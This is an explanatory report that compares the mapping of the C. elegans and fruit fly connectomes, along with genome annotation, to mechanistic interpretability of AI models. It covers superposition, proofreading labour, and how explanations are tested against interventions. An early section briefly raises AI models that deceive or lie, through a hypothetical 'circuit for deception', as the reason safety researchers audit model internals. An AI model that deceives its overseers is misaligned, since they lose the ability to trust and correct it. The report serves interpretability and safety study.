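# Connectomics and genome annotation as precedents for mapping neural networks

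## What mapping a large system involves

Connectomics is the branch of neuroscience that maps how nerve cells connect. Genome annotation means finding the genes in a DNA sequence and recording what each one does. Both fields study systems far too large for people to map by eye, and they use a similar method: machines make a first pass and people correct it. More recently, researchers have tried to map artificial neural networks, the programs behind chatbots and other modern AI. In this field, called mechanistic interpretability, researchers try to explain a trained network by its internal parts and how they interact.

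Connectomics and genome annotation are the closest precedents for mapping artificial neural networks. They give some idea of how much effort and expense a full map takes, how much automation reduces both, and what people could do with the finished map. A common view is that the projects produced maps but not understanding. That view is hard to assess without first distinguishing a map of a system from an explanation of how it works, because a project can produce one without the other.

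### Brains, genomes and neural networks

A neuron is a nerve cell that collects signals through branches called dendrites and sends its own signal down a fibre, the axon, to other neurons, often thousands of them. A synapse is the contact point where one neuron passes a signal to another. A connectome is a map of all the neurons in a brain or nervous system and the synapses between them. *From Pixels to Minds* (Jain and Lichtman, 2026) puts the number of synapses in a human brain in the trillions.

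A genome is an organism's complete DNA, which biologists write as a string using four letters. The human genome is about three billion letters long. A gene is a stretch of the string that a cell copies to make a working molecule, usually a protein. The string has no spaces or punctuation that clearly separate one gene from the next, so finding the genes is a separate task from reading the letters.

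An artificial neural network is a very long calculation. Each "neuron" is one small step that multiplies some numbers by weights, adds up the results, and passes on a number that depends on the sum. Training sets the weights, which then stay fixed. The activations are the numbers that flow through the network on a particular input, so they differ for every sentence a language model processes. Loosely, a weight is like a synapse and an activation is like a neuron's firing. *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026) describes each neuron in a language model as adding a fixed list of numbers, scaled by its activation, to a running total that later layers use.

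A feature is a direction or pattern in the activations that researchers take to represent one thing, such as "this text is in French". A circuit is a set of connected neurons or features that together carry out a computation. In an image-recognition example from *Interpretability Dreams* (Olah, 2023), detectors for a dog's snout, fur and eyes come in the layer just before a detector for the whole head. A search for a "dog head" signal in that earlier layer will succeed even if the network has no dog-head feature there yet, because snout, fur and eyes together predict a dog's head very well.

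Features need not match up with neurons, because a network can represent more features than it has dimensions (roughly, numbers available to store them in). Researchers call this superposition. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026) works through the smallest case, in which a single number stores two features. The number is 1 when only the first feature is present, −1 when only the second is, and 0 when neither is. Both features can be read from the number unless they occur together, when they cancel to 0 as if neither were present. If each is independently present on one input in a hundred, they occur together on one input in ten thousand. However, someone who inspects the number sees it respond to two unrelated things.

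### The ambition of a complete inventory

Some researchers have hoped to list everything a model represents or computes, so that they could check the list for anything dangerous. Elhage and colleagues (2022), in *Toy Models of Superposition*, wanted to "identify and enumerate over all features" for this reason. With a partial list, a researcher might find a circuit for deception, but could never show that none exists.

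Olah describes the goal as supporting claims such as "a model will never lie". Ordinary testing can't support such claims, because machine learning researchers usually measure average performance over a known range of inputs, and these claims must hold even in the worst case on inputs that nobody has tried. A complete set of features would at least give researchers a finite list to check. Olah calls the idea vague and highly speculative.

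The two AI companies most associated with this work have since put nearer goals first. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (Smith, Nanda and colleagues, 2025) reports that Google DeepMind's team had moved away from ambitious reverse engineering. *Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 2026) reports a similar shift at Anthropic, whose team had long aimed to understand models fully. Lindsey's reasons are largely about urgency. Models increasingly solve problems without writing down their reasoning, so safety teams need ways to inspect internal activity now. These changes suggest that both teams think a complete inventory is far off, but they don't prove that it is impossible.

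Human labour alone won't produce a map of a large neural network. Take a person-year as 2,000 hours. At one second per weight, a model with 35 billion weights would take about 4,900 person-years to read, and the readers would learn almost nothing, since a single weight means little. Reading features would be more useful. Shi and colleagues cite dictionaries of 16 million learned features for OpenAI's GPT-4 and 34 million for Anthropic's Claude 3 Sonnet. If a person needed ten minutes to examine and describe each feature (a guess), the 34 million would take about 2,800 person-years. That dictionary covers a single layer of one model from 2024, and the researchers who built it expected the model's full set of features to be orders of magnitude larger.

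The GPT-4 dictionary also left a lot out. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Batson and colleagues, 2025) reports that when researchers replaced the model's own activity with what the 16 million features could reconstruct, GPT-4 predicted text only as well as a model trained with a tenth of the computing power. The sum above therefore covers an incomplete list of features.

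Two approaches might solve the labour problem. First, people may not need to read the features one by one. Olah points out that features often come in families, such as "word X in language Y", and that people can understand a very large database if it has a structure. Second, language models could write the descriptions. Olah takes that option seriously but would rather avoid it, because it means relying on AI to audit the safety of AI. He is open to a compromise in which AI speeds up the work and people verify the important parts.

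### Four stages, shown on a night light

Making and using a map involves four stages: acquiring raw data, dividing it into units, annotating the units, and explaining the system's behaviour. A small electronic circuit can illustrate all four. Suppose someone finds a battery-powered night light with no manual.

First they photograph both sides of the circuit board. This is the raw data, and so far it is only coloured pixels.

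Next they decide which pixels belong to which component and trace the copper tracks between components. They find six components, whose thirteen leads meet at five junctions. They can get the wiring plan wrong if a scratch makes one track look like two or a blob of solder makes two tracks look like one.

Then they annotate the parts, which are a 6-volt battery, a lamp, a small resistor that protects the lamp, a fixed resistor of 100,000 ohms, a light sensor, and a transistor. The light sensor's resistance is about 1,000 ohms in daylight and a million in the dark. The transistor works here as a switch, turning the lamp on when the voltage at its control lead reaches about 0.6 volts.

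The last step is to explain how the circuit works. The fixed resistor and the sensor are connected in series across the battery, and the transistor's control lead connects to the point between them. If the sensor's resistance is R ohms, the voltage at that point is 6 × R / (R + 100,000). In daylight this is about 0.06 volts, so the lamp stays off. As evening falls, R rises, and at about 11,000 ohms the voltage reaches 0.6 volts and the lamp comes on.

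With this account, one can predict the results of changes nobody has tried. Halving the fixed resistor's value should make the lamp come on earlier in the evening, when R is about 5,600 ohms. Removing the sensor should keep the lamp on all day. Swapping the sensor and the fixed resistor should make the lamp light up by day and go dark at night.

The reversed lamp has the same parts list as the original, which is a problem for any attempt to establish safety from a list of parts. *Critiques of Interpretability*, a textbook section from the French AI safety centre CeSIA, makes a similar objection to "enumerative safety", the plan of checking every feature for danger. It argues that the risk often lies in high-level behaviour and not in any single feature. One reply is to include the wiring in the inventory, though this makes the inventory much longer.

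How complete the map has to be depends on the question. Someone can explain why the lamp comes on at dusk without noticing the resistor that protects it, but they need to map every part to rule out a hidden radio receiver that switches the lamp off on command. Labels matter too. A wiring plan without component values would show that the sensor affects the lamp, but not the light level at which the lamp switches, or even whether darkness turns it on or off. Similarly, Jain and Lichtman say that a purely anatomical map of a brain leaves out most of the chemistry, and that a simulation also needs the strengths of the synapses.

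The same stages look like this in the larger systems:

| Stage | Brain | Genome | Language model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Acquiring raw data | Microscope images of very thin slices | The sequence of DNA letters | A copy of the weights and a record of activations |
| Dividing it into units | Separate neurons and their synapses | The start and end of each gene | Neurons, or features learned from the activations |
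| Annotating the units | Cell types and chemical signals | What each gene's product does | What each unit responds to and what it affects |
| Explaining behaviour | The effect of silencing a neuron | The effect of disabling a gene | The output on new text, or after a change to a unit |

For anyone who has a language model's weights, the first stage takes almost no work. Lillicrap and Kording (2019) observe in *What does it mean to understand a neural network?* that the full set of weights is in one sense already a complete description of the network. Sharkey and colleagues therefore start at the second stage. They divide reverse engineering into decomposing a network, describing its components and validating the descriptions.

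Researchers disagree most about the second stage. Biologists can usually see that a neuron is a unit because a membrane surrounds it. Sharkey and colleagues argue that an artificial network's neurons and layers don't make good units, since a neuron often responds to several unrelated things and a layer is too coarse. For this reason, many researchers use sparse autoencoders, which are small add-on networks that represent a model's activity as a few active features from a large dictionary.

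Several researchers now think the field gave up on neurons too early. Cammarata (2026), in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, recalls that a 2023 project he started at OpenAI found about 1.7% of neurons interpretable by its most generous measure. His preliminary audits of a newer model, Qwen3-32B, suggest that roughly 90% of "neuron poles", which treat a neuron's positive and negative firing separately, have one main job. He warns that the figure depends on what counts as a single job and how much weak firing is examined. Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026), in *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, provide firmer evidence from a related model. When they switched off the weakest 92.2% of neuron activations on each pass, the model's prediction error rose by only 2.9%. If neurons turn out to be good units, the second stage also takes little work, and most of the effort moves to annotation and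 explanation.

Even when the features are good, the connections between them may mislead. *Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model* (Turner, Wu and Batson, 2026) discusses large weights between features that never occur together in real text. On a map, such a weight looks like a working connection, though it may contribute nothing useful or even do harm.

### What counts as an explanation

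For comparing these projects, an explanation is an account that shows how the parts produce the behaviour and correctly predicts the effect of new inputs or interventions. An intervention is a deliberate change to the system, such as cutting a wire, silencing a neuron or disabling a gene. Sharkey and colleagues use a slightly looser standard for neural networks. In their view, someone understands a network's decisions if they can use knowledge of its mechanisms to predict its behaviour, even on arbitrary inputs, or to achieve another practical goal such as better control. Shi and colleagues set a stricter standard for the highest of their six levels of claim about features, which requires an account to predict the results of changes it was not fitted to.

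Explanations should be tested by their predictions because plausible ones are easy to produce. Méloux, Dirupo and colleagues (2025) named their paper, *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability*, after a 2009 study that put a dead salmon in a brain scanner and showed it photographs of people. The standard analysis of the time found apparent brain activity related to the emotions in the pictures. They argue that interpretability has the same problem, since its methods can produce convincing explanations of networks with random weights, which have learned nothing. Shi and colleagues cite a similar result for labels, in which confident descriptions fitted 82% of random directions in a network's activity and 80% of its real coordinates.

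A label can also be accurate but a poor guide to interventions. Shi and colleagues review a small test from May 2026, in which a language model had to pick out which of three to five similar features would steer the response to a prompt. A perfect ranking scores 0, and random guessing would score 0.5. Given examples of the text that activates each feature, the model scored 0.457, barely better than chance. Adding each feature's downstream connections instead of more description improved the score to 0.381, and supplying everything available improved it to 0.355. The experimenters chose candidates with similar activating text, so this was a hard test for labels. Still, it is some evidence that knowing the connections helps, and that a map with both labels and connections can leave most of a system unexplained.

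Other researchers define understanding differently. Jain and Lichtman would count a neural circuit as understood if scientists could simulate its activity, predict what happens when they silence neurons or cut connections, and generate realistic artificial wiring. This report uses the second test, predicting the effects of interventions. Simulating a language model doesn't by itself show understanding, because a copy predicts the original perfectly, under any input or intervention, without explaining anything. The predictions have to come from an account of the model's parts, not from running a copy. Nobody can copy a brain that way, so if a simulation built from a connectome behaved like the animal, that would be evidence that the map had captured what matters, even if nobody could yet explain how the simulation worked.

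*A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025) argues that a good explanation should expose the structure that lets a model handle new data. It identifies structure with compressibility, which is close to requiring an explanation short enough for a person to grasp. Lillicrap and Kording also look for a compact description, but they doubt that one always exists. They conjecture that the rules by which a brain develops and learns may be far simpler than the finished brain, which might have no compact description. In that case, an explanation could pass every test of prediction and still be too long for anyone to read.

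## The worm C. elegans: a complete wiring diagram traced by hand

*Caenorhabditis elegans* is a transparent worm about a millimetre long that lives in soil and eats bacteria. In 1986 it became the first animal with a published map of essentially its whole nervous system, so biologists have had forty years to learn what such a map is useful for. The worm is unusually easy to map because an adult hermaphrodite (the other sex is male) has exactly 302 neurons, compared with roughly 130,000 in a fruit fly. Every hermaphrodite has the same neurons, so biologists have named each one and can identify it in other hermaphrodites.

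### Making the diagram

Sydney Brenner, a molecular biologist in Cambridge, started the project in the 1960s to learn how genes build a nervous system and how the nervous system produces behaviour. A full wiring diagram would let him study the two questions separately. *The beginning of connectomics* (Emmons, 2015) describes his search for an animal small enough to map with an electron microscope, the only instrument that could show synapses. Brenner almost rejected *C. elegans* because the first specimen, a larva with an impenetrable skin, gave poor images.

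White, Southgate and colleagues describe their method in *The Structure of the Nervous System of the Nematode Caenorhabditis elegans* (1986). They embedded worms in resin and cut them crosswise with a diamond knife into slices about 50 nanometres thick. They photographed every slice through the nerve ring, a dense bundle around the throat that is the closest thing the worm has to a brain. Where the fibres ran in simple parallel bundles, they usually needed only every third slice. They then labelled each fibre's cross-section and carried the label from one print to the next, through about 8,000 in all. When two labelled tracks met at a branch, the researchers replaced one label with the other. Finally, they followed every fibre through the stack again and listed its synapses.

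This procedure put each synapse on two lists, one for each partner, and the team rechecked any that appeared on only one. They also looked for improbable structures, such as a fibre that joined two cell bodies or none, and for breaks in the worm's left-right symmetry. The most common errors occurred when someone following a long, featureless bundle switched two labels.

Brenner had hoped that a computer would do much of this. John White joined in 1969 to program one and built a tracing system, but it never worked well enough on a machine with 64 kilobytes of memory. White and a technician, Eileen Southgate, did most of the tracing by hand. Emmons puts the time from White's arrival to the finished diagram at 15 years. If two to four people worked on it full time (a guess), it took 30 to 60 person-years, or about 200 to 400 hours per neuron. Emmons and his colleagues later used better software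 to finish mapping the male's tail in two years. That comparison slightly overstates how much time the software saved, since an earlier researcher had already marked up most of those images by hand.

The 1986 diagram sorts the 302 neurons into 118 classes. It includes about 5,000 chemical synapses, 2,000 junctions between neurons and muscles, and 600 gap junctions, which are direct electrical links between cells. The diagram doesn't exactly match any single worm, because White and colleagues combined images from several animals and filled a gap in the rear half of the body with data from a male.

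The tracing was very accurate. Biologists later made individual neurons glow in living worms and found only one tracing error, according to Emmons. The list of synapses was less complete. *Developmental trajectory of Caenorhabditis elegans nervous system governs its structural organization* notes that later analysis of the images turned up many more connections. The glowing neurons might not have revealed these omissions, because they show where a neuron's branches run but not every contact it makes. Varshney and colleagues published a revised diagram in 2011, and Cook and colleagues published diagrams of the whole animal in both sexes in 2019.

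The wiring also differs from worm to worm, even though the cells are the same. *The time is ripe to reverse engineer an entire nervous system* (Haspel, Baker and colleagues, 2023) cites 2021 reconstructions by Brittin and colleagues and by Witvliet and colleagues as evidence. So the 1986 map included every neuron but missed some connections, and it only approximately describes the wiring of any given worm.

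### Explaining the response to touch

A worm backs away when stroked near the head with an eyebrow hair and moves forward when stroked near the tail. Chalfie, Sulston and colleagues (1985), in *The neural circuit for touch sensitivity in Caenorhabditis elegans*, traced this behaviour to a circuit of six touch receptors, five pairs of interneurons (neurons that pass signals between other neurons) and 69 motor neurons, which drive the muscles. They used the wiring data before the full diagram came out.

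The hypothesis came from electron microscope images, which showed a few neurons that looked like touch receptors. These neurons ran just under the skin and contained unusually large microtubules, the stiff tubes that help support a cell. The receptors near the head connected to the circuit for backward movement, and those in the tail connected to the circuit for forward movement. Researchers had also inferred these motor circuits from the images. One set of motor neurons had the right layout to drive the worm forward, and another set, with the opposite polarity, had the right layout to drive it backward.

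The images couldn't show whether all of this was right, partly because they don't show whether a synapse excites or inhibits the next cell. Chalfie and colleagues therefore used a laser to kill the precursors of chosen neurons and watched how the worms behaved. Worms without the suspected receptors no longer responded to the hair. Killing the different classes of motor neuron confirmed their roles in the same way. More evidence came from *Ascaris*, a 10-centimetre parasite of pigs whose motor neurons clearly correspond to those of *C. elegans* and are large enough for electrical recording.

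The experiments also revealed a difference between the touch receptors that a researcher with only the map would have had no good reason to expect. *Mechanosensory molecules and circuits in C. elegans*, a 2014 review, reports that three of the six receptors trigger the backward escape and two trigger the forward one. The sixth, PVM, responds to touch, but it isn't needed for the escape and can't trigger it alone.

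This is an explanation by the standard of predicting the effects of interventions, because it implies that a worm without its tail receptors should no longer flee forward from a light touch but should still back away from a touch near the head. Its scope is narrow, though, since harsh touch involves different neurons.

The diagram also helped explain a mutant. Worms with a defective *unc-4* gene crawl forward normally, but when touched on the head they curl up instead of reversing. White compared their wiring with the normal diagram and found that motor neurons on the worm's underside that drive backward movement received input from the interneurons for forward movement. Other researchers later found that *unc-4* controls the activity of other genes. Together, these findings linked a gene to a wiring fault and the fault to a behaviour, the kind of result Brenner had wanted from the start.

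Most of the worm's behaviour was harder to explain. Circuits in and around the nerve ring control how it finds food, avoids danger and chooses between the two. *Comprehensive analysis of the C. elegans connectome reveals novel circuits and functions* (Emmons, 2024) reports that no clear circuits were apparent there, because the neurons are so heavily cross-connected that a signal could get from any one to nearly any other in a few steps. Nearly four decades after the diagram appeared, the paper still described the functions of many neurons as unknown. Emmons did learn more from the revised maps, which divide into ten groups of neurons that roughly match broad kinds of behaviour.

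### Testing the wiring against activity

Laser experiments test a circuit that researchers have already chosen. Randi, Sharma and colleagues (2023) tested the wiring of the whole head in *Neural signal propagation atlas of Caenorhabditis elegans*. They engineered worms in which purple light could activate any neuron, a fluorescent indicator showed each neuron's calcium level (a sign of activity), and coloured markers identified each neuron. They held the worm still, aimed a spot of light about the size of one neuron at a single cell for 0.3 or 0.5 seconds, and recorded how the others responded. They stimulated another neuron every 30 seconds, for up to 40 minutes per worm.

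Randi and colleagues measured 23,433 pairs of neurons across 113 worms, about two thirds of the possible pairs in the head. In 1,310 of the pairs, or 6%, the second neuron responded to the first reliably enough to pass a strict statistical test. Some of the other pairs may still be functionally connected, since many of them also failed a separate test for showing that a pair was not. A response doesn't prove that there is a direct synapse, because the signal may have travelled through other neurons.

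Directly wired pairs of neurons were more likely to respond than pairs several steps apart, but a large fraction of the directly wired pairs tested as not functionally connected.

Synapse counts describe only direct connections, so comparing them with the measured responses isn't quite fair. Randi and colleagues therefore built a simulation that let signals travel along every path in the wiring diagram. They took the strength of each connection from its synapses and guessed from gene activity whether it was excitatory or inhibitory. Pairs for which the simulation predicted a large response did tend to have larger measured ones. The predicted sizes were poor, however. The usual score for this is

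R² = 1 − (squared error of the predictions ÷ squared error from guessing the average every time)

A perfect prediction scores 1, and guessing the average response for every pair scores 0. The simulation scored below 0.

To test whether the guessed strengths were wrong rather than the wiring, Randi and colleagues fitted the strengths and signs of the connections to their own measurements, without adding any connection missing from the diagram. The model's agreement with the measured signals improved but remained poor.

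One reason for caution is that the engineered worms were unhealthy, moving at 0.02 to 0.03 millimetres a second when free, compared with 0.15 for normal worms. Another is that the simulation relied on assumptions about timing and how neurons respond, which may explain some of the mismatch. The finding that some directly wired pairs had no functional connection is better evidence, because it doesn't depend on the simulation.

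Randi and colleagues also tried to predict which neurons become more and less active together when nobody is stimulating them. Raw synapse counts predicted this badly, and the simulation did somewhat better. A model built from the measured responses did best, so measuring the signals was more useful for this prediction than knowing the wiring.

### Signals that bypass the synapses

The diagram doesn't show signalling by neuropeptides, small protein-like molecules that a neuron releases into the surrounding fluid. They drift until they reach a neuron with a matching receptor, so the two neurons need no synapse between them. White and colleagues warned in 1986 that such signals would not show up in electron microscope images.

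Randi and colleagues repeated their experiment on 18 mutant worms that have trouble releasing neuropeptides. The mutants had a smaller proportion of functional connections, and their signals matched the wiring diagram better than those of normal worms, though still poorly. The clearest case was a neuron called RID, which has few and weak outgoing synapses. Many neurons responded when the experimenters activated it. Three types that the simulation predicted would not respond did so strongly in normal worms and weakly or not at all in the mutants. All three have receptors for peptides that RID makes. The shortest wired routes from RID to these neurons take two or three steps and depend on single-contact synapses that appear in only one of four worms' wiring diagrams.

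A search for other cases found 53 pairs that had a functional connection in normal worms and reliably lacked one in the mutants. This is probably an undercount, since a pair that communicates through both wiring and neuropeptides wouldn't qualify. Still, 53 is only 4% of the 1,310 functional connections, and the mutants' signals remained hard to predict from their wiring. Neuropeptides explain part of the mismatch, but it isn't clear how much.

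Bentley, Branicky and colleagues (2016), in *The Multilayer Connectome of Caenorhabditis elegans*, had already mapped some of these wireless links from gene activity. Ripoll-Sánchez, Watteyne and colleagues (2023), in *The neuropeptidergic connectome of C. elegans*, produced a much fuller draft. They drew a connection wherever one neuron makes a peptide, another makes a receptor for it, and the two are close enough. They took the matches between peptides and receptors from a laboratory screen of more than 55,000 possible combinations and narrowed them to 92 pairs of genes. To decide what "close enough" meant, they looked for receptors on neurons that never touch a neuron making the right peptide, and found so many that the peptides must travel between neurons that aren't in contact. They kept two versions of the map, one that limits signals to neurons in the same nerve bundle and one that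 allows them across a whole body region, such as the head.

| Network | Share of possible connections present |
|---|---|
| Synapses | 2.5% |
| Neuropeptides, same bundle | 34% |
| Neuropeptides, same body region | 44% |

Only about 5% of the peptide links in the stricter version coincide with a chemical synapse. Some neurons have few or no connections on one map but many on the other. The CAN pair, for example, has no chemical synapses but many peptide links in both directions.

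Unlike a synapse, which is a structure that somebody has seen, a peptide link is an inference that one neuron could signal to another. It doesn't establish when the peptide is released or whether enough of it arrives to matter. Many of these links may do nothing most of the time.

### One diagram, several behaviours

Ten years before these studies, Bargmann and Marder (2013), in *From the connectome to brain function*, described what one needs to know besides the wiring, including how neurons behave over time, how chemicals alter them (neuromodulation), and the existence of parallel circuits. Haspel and colleagues quote their remark that one couldn't simply get from a wiring diagram to "the dynamics of even two neurons".

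A made-up example shows why. Suppose two neurons inhibit each other. If each weakens after firing for a while, they will take turns, because the active one eventually becomes too weak to silence the other. If neither weakens, whichever fires first will keep the other silent indefinitely. The wiring diagram is the same in both cases. Like the night light diagram, it leaves out the component values, and in an animal those values can change from minute to minute.

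The best-known real example is in crabs and lobsters, where a cluster of 26 to 30 neurons controls the movements of the foregut. *Dopamine*, a review of how that chemical affects circuits for movement, describes two rhythms from this cluster, a faster one for filtering food and a slower one for chewing. Neuromodulators change the properties of the neurons and the strength of their synapses, so individual neurons take part in different movements. Researchers know the cluster's wiring from anatomy and electrical recording, but that wasn't enough to predict its output, because they also had to work out what each neuromodulator does.

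A map can be useful without predicting behaviour by itself, because it can narrow the hypotheses. The worm's 302 neurons form about 90,000 ordered pairs, but Ripoll-Sánchez and colleagues count only approximately 2,300 synaptic connections. Anyone looking for a direct wired link can therefore ignore more than 97% of the pairs. This was decisive for the touch circuit, because it left a few candidates that researchers could test with a laser. The diagram was also needed to recognise RID's signals as wireless, because it showed how weak the wired routes were.

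I think this reply is right about the synaptic map but weaker for neuropeptides. If a third of all pairs are possible links, the neuropeptide map still leaves about 31,000 to consider. It would help to know which are active in, say, a hungry worm, but the map doesn't include that.

### Simulating the whole worm

OpenWorm, an open-science project, has been building a simulation of the worm for more than a decade. *OpenWorm*, an overview from 2018, describes the simulation's two main parts: Sibernetic, which simulates the body and the fluid or gel around it, and c302, which simulates networks of neurons. The project's *Master Reference List* includes the 1985 touch circuit among the results to check the simulation against. This is a sensible choice because the response to touch is one of the few behaviours that biologists can already explain.

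Haspel and colleagues admire OpenWorm but argue that it never had the data it needed. Many different combinations of neuron properties can produce the same behaviour, so nobody can infer what a worm's neurons do from how it crawls. A simulated worm can therefore crawl convincingly even if its neurons behave differently from a real worm's.

The same worry applies to newer simulations. BAAIWorm, from the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence, links models of the worm's brain, body and surroundings. *From small brains to smart machines*, a 2026 review, describes a simulation with this three-part design and suggests that it can replace some slow experiments on live worms. That seems safe only for kinds of experiment where researchers have already compared the simulation with real worms. *Modular integration of neural connectomics, dynamics and biomechanics* (2025) also joins the wiring to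 a simulated body, to look for the pathways from sensation to movement.

Smaller models are easier to check. *A data-driven biology-based network model reproduces C. elegans premotor neural dynamics*, from December 2025, models only a core set of neurons that control forward and backward movement. It simulates stimulating these neurons one at a time and compares the results with the measurements from Randi and colleagues. Without stimulation, the simulated network settles into a state that favours forward movement, which agrees with earlier findings about the worm.

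Haspel and colleagues propose to collect the missing data directly by measuring every neuron's input-output function, the rule that gives its activity from its own internal state and the activity of the cells that influence it. Neuropeptide signals would count as inputs too. The experimenters would breed worms in which a few random neurons respond to light, stimulate those neurons, record all the others, and pool the results across animals. A simulation built from these rules should then reproduce how a group of real worms would react to any stimulus, including the differences between individuals. The plan leaves out learning and other slow changes.

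Haspel and colleagues estimate that this would take about 900,000 seconds of recording, for example 1,000 seconds from each of 900 worms. (The paper gives this as 250 days, but it is 250 hours.) One automated microscope could handle about 50,000 worms a year, so recording time doesn't look like the obstacle. But the estimate rests on simple models, and they consider it quite uncertain because nobody knows how complicated the worm's neurons are.

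## The fruit fly connectome: automated tracing and human correction

A fruit fly can walk, fly, court a mate, navigate and form long-term memories with a brain of roughly 140,000 neurons. Tracing them by hand at the pace of the worm project, perhaps 200 to 400 hours per neuron, would take 14,000 to 28,000 person-years. The first published map of a whole adult fly brain took about 33 person-years of human tracing work, by the project's own estimate, because software traced almost everything first and people then corrected its mistakes.

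Biologists have mapped all or part of the adult fly's nervous system this way several times, and the teams behind three of the maps published estimates of the labour. *A connectome and analysis of the adult Drosophila central brain* (Scheffer, Xu and colleagues, 2020) presents the "hemibrain", which covers about half of one female's central brain and contains about 25,000 neurons. *Neuronal wiring diagram of an adult brain* (Dorkenwald, Matsliah and colleagues, 2024) describes the whole brain of another female, with 139,255 neurons and 54.5 million synapses between them. This map is called FlyWire, after the online community that built it. *Sexual dimorphism in the complete connectome of the Drosophila male central nervous system* (Berg, Beckett and colleagues, 2025) maps a male's brain and nerve cord, the insect equivalent of a spinal cord, which together contain 166,691 neurons. The journal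 *Cell* published the male map in September 2026.

### From slices to segments

FlyWire uses images that another team made public in 2018. That team cut a fly's brain into sections 40 nanometres thick and photographed them with an electron microscope at 4 nanometres per pixel. Sections shift and warp, so a fibre can seem to jump sideways from one picture to the next. Dorkenwald and colleagues realigned the pictures with a neural network that predicts how far each part of a section must move to match the neighbouring section.

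Another network then predicted where the membranes between cells were. Software used these predictions to divide the brain into small pieces and join neighbouring pieces wherever there was little sign of a membrane between them. The resulting segmentation gave every voxel (a three-dimensional pixel) an identity number. In a perfect segmentation, all the voxels of one cell would have the same number. The hemibrain and male teams instead used a flood-filling network, which starts from one point inside a cell and spreads outwards until it reaches the cell's edges.

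FlyWire found the synapses in a separate step, using a program trained on 1,965 synapses from three small cubes of tissue in a single brain region. For each voxel, the program estimates whether it belongs to the receiving side of a synapse and, if so, where the sending side is. It identified about 244 million candidate synapses. Dorkenwald and colleagues removed duplicates, low-confidence cases and those with an end outside any segment, which left about 130 million.

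Nobody checked the automatically detected synapses one by one. The hemibrain has about 60 million receiving sites, and Scheffer and colleagues calculated that one trained person checking 1,000 a day would need more than 230 working years. FlyWire's users instead rely on repeated detections. A single detected synapse between two neurons may be a mistake, but five mistakes between the same two neurons are unlikely if errors occur independently. For most of their analyses, Dorkenwald and colleagues therefore count two neurons as connected only if they share at least five synapses. This threshold doesn't help where the detection program makes the same mistake repeatedly, and the program is known to perform worse on sensory neurons.

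Unlike the worm's diagram, the fly maps omit electrical junctions, which are too hard to see in images at these resolutions.

### False merges and false splits

Automated segmentation makes two kinds of mistake. A false split breaks one neuron into several segments, and a false merge joins two neurons into one. If the software cuts off the end of an axon, all the connections made there disappear from that neuron's list. If it joins the axon to a passing fibre from another neuron, the list gains connections the neuron doesn't have.

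Tracing software can make fewer false splits by accepting more false merges. The hemibrain team measured how far, on average, one could follow a fibre before reaching a tracing error. In their first, cautious segmentation, the distance was 163 micrometres, and only 0.25% of the wiring lay in segments with a false merge. When they let the software join pieces more readily, the distance rose to 585 micrometres, but 27.6% of the wiring lay in segments with at least one false merge.

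Earlier projects had gone to great lengths to avoid false merges because they were so hard to undo. Scheffer and colleagues could tolerate them because they had a better editing tool. When a proofreader noticed an odd shape, such as a neuron with too many branches, they marked a few points that belonged to different cells, and the software immediately redrew the boundary. People were still much better than machines at noticing these odd shapes.

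False splits are far more common, and no project has tried to fix them all. FlyWire's proofreaders focused on each neuron's backbone, the thicker branches that contain microtubules. They mostly did not reattach twigs, the thin side branches without microtubules, unless they came across one by chance or a biologist wanted it for a study.

They also took the segments roughly in order of importance. They began in the central brain with every segment that contained a cell nucleus, extending it as far as they could and cutting away any pieces of other cells. Next they worked through the remaining segments in descending order of synapse count, stopping at 100 synapses. Finally they went through the smaller segments that had at least one connection of 15 synapses or more.

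In FlyWire's early years, fly laboratories did much of this work by correcting the neurons they were studying. Paid teams organised from Princeton and Cambridge later did most of what remained, helped by volunteers, some from Eyewire, an online brain-mapping game. Before editing the real map, paid team members practised on an average of more than 200 cells each in a test dataset.

### Counting the labour

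FlyWire's software recorded every correction, so Dorkenwald and colleagues could estimate the total labour from the number of edits:

3,013,513 edits × 79 seconds ≈ 66,100 hours

66,100 hours ÷ 2,000 hours a year ≈ 33.1 person-years

Spread over 139,255 neurons, this is about 22 edits and 28 minutes per neuron.

Dorkenwald and colleagues call this a rough estimate, and the 79 seconds is its weakest part. It comes from 29,135 timed tasks early in the project, when people were correcting whole cells in the central brain. Tasks with only a few edits took much longer per edit, because the proofreader still had to inspect the whole segment, and the later round consisted largely of such tasks. They therefore averaged a faster rate for the early round with a slower one for the later round, weighting the two equally because the rounds had similar numbers of tasks. If the early tasks involved more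 edits each, as seems likely, equal weighting makes the total somewhat too high. But counting edits leaves out the time people spent on training and identifying neurons.

The number of edits also varied widely between neurons. *Neurotransmitter classification from electron microscopy images at synaptic sites in Drosophila melanogaster* (Eckstein et al., 2024) reports that an early batch of 27,706 neurons took 1,366,543 edits, or about 49 each. If nobody edited those neurons again, the rest needed about 15 each. Size probably explains some of the difference. More than half of the brain's neurons lie entirely within the optic lobes, which process vision, and optic lobe neurons average 0.7 millimetres of wiring, compared with 2.1 millimetres for central brain neurons.

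Scheffer and colleagues also report over 50 person-years of proofreading in about two calendar years. For the male fly, Berg and colleagues estimate 44 person-years from their edit logs and task records. Their 29 proofreaders worked over three years, which would have come to 87 person-years if everyone had worked full time throughout.

| | Hemibrain | FlyWire | Male nervous system |
|---|---|---|---|
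| Neurons | about 25,000 | 139,255 | 166,691 |
| Proofreading (person-years) | over 50 | 33 | 44 |
| Labour per neuron | about 4 hours | 28 minutes | 32 minutes |
| Synapses between mapped neurons | 20 million | 54.5 million | 125 million |
| Labour per synapse | 18 seconds | 4.4 seconds | 2.5 seconds |

In the table, labour per neuron falls eightfold in four years and then levels off, but the trend depends on the unit. The male map took slightly more labour per neuron than FlyWire, but little more than half as much per synapse. Neither unit allows a fair comparison. Most of FlyWire's neurons are small optic lobe cells, which the hemibrain largely lacks, so labour per neuron would have fallen even if proofreaders had worked no faster. The synapse counts come from different detection programs run on different kinds of images.

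For the hemibrain and the male, an ion beam shaved away 8 nanometres of tissue at a time while a microscope photographed the exposed surface. This gives equally fine detail in all three directions, which makes segmentation and proofreading easier, but it is slower and more expensive than photographing slices. Imaging the male took seven customised microscopes 13 months, and the 44 person-years do not include this work.

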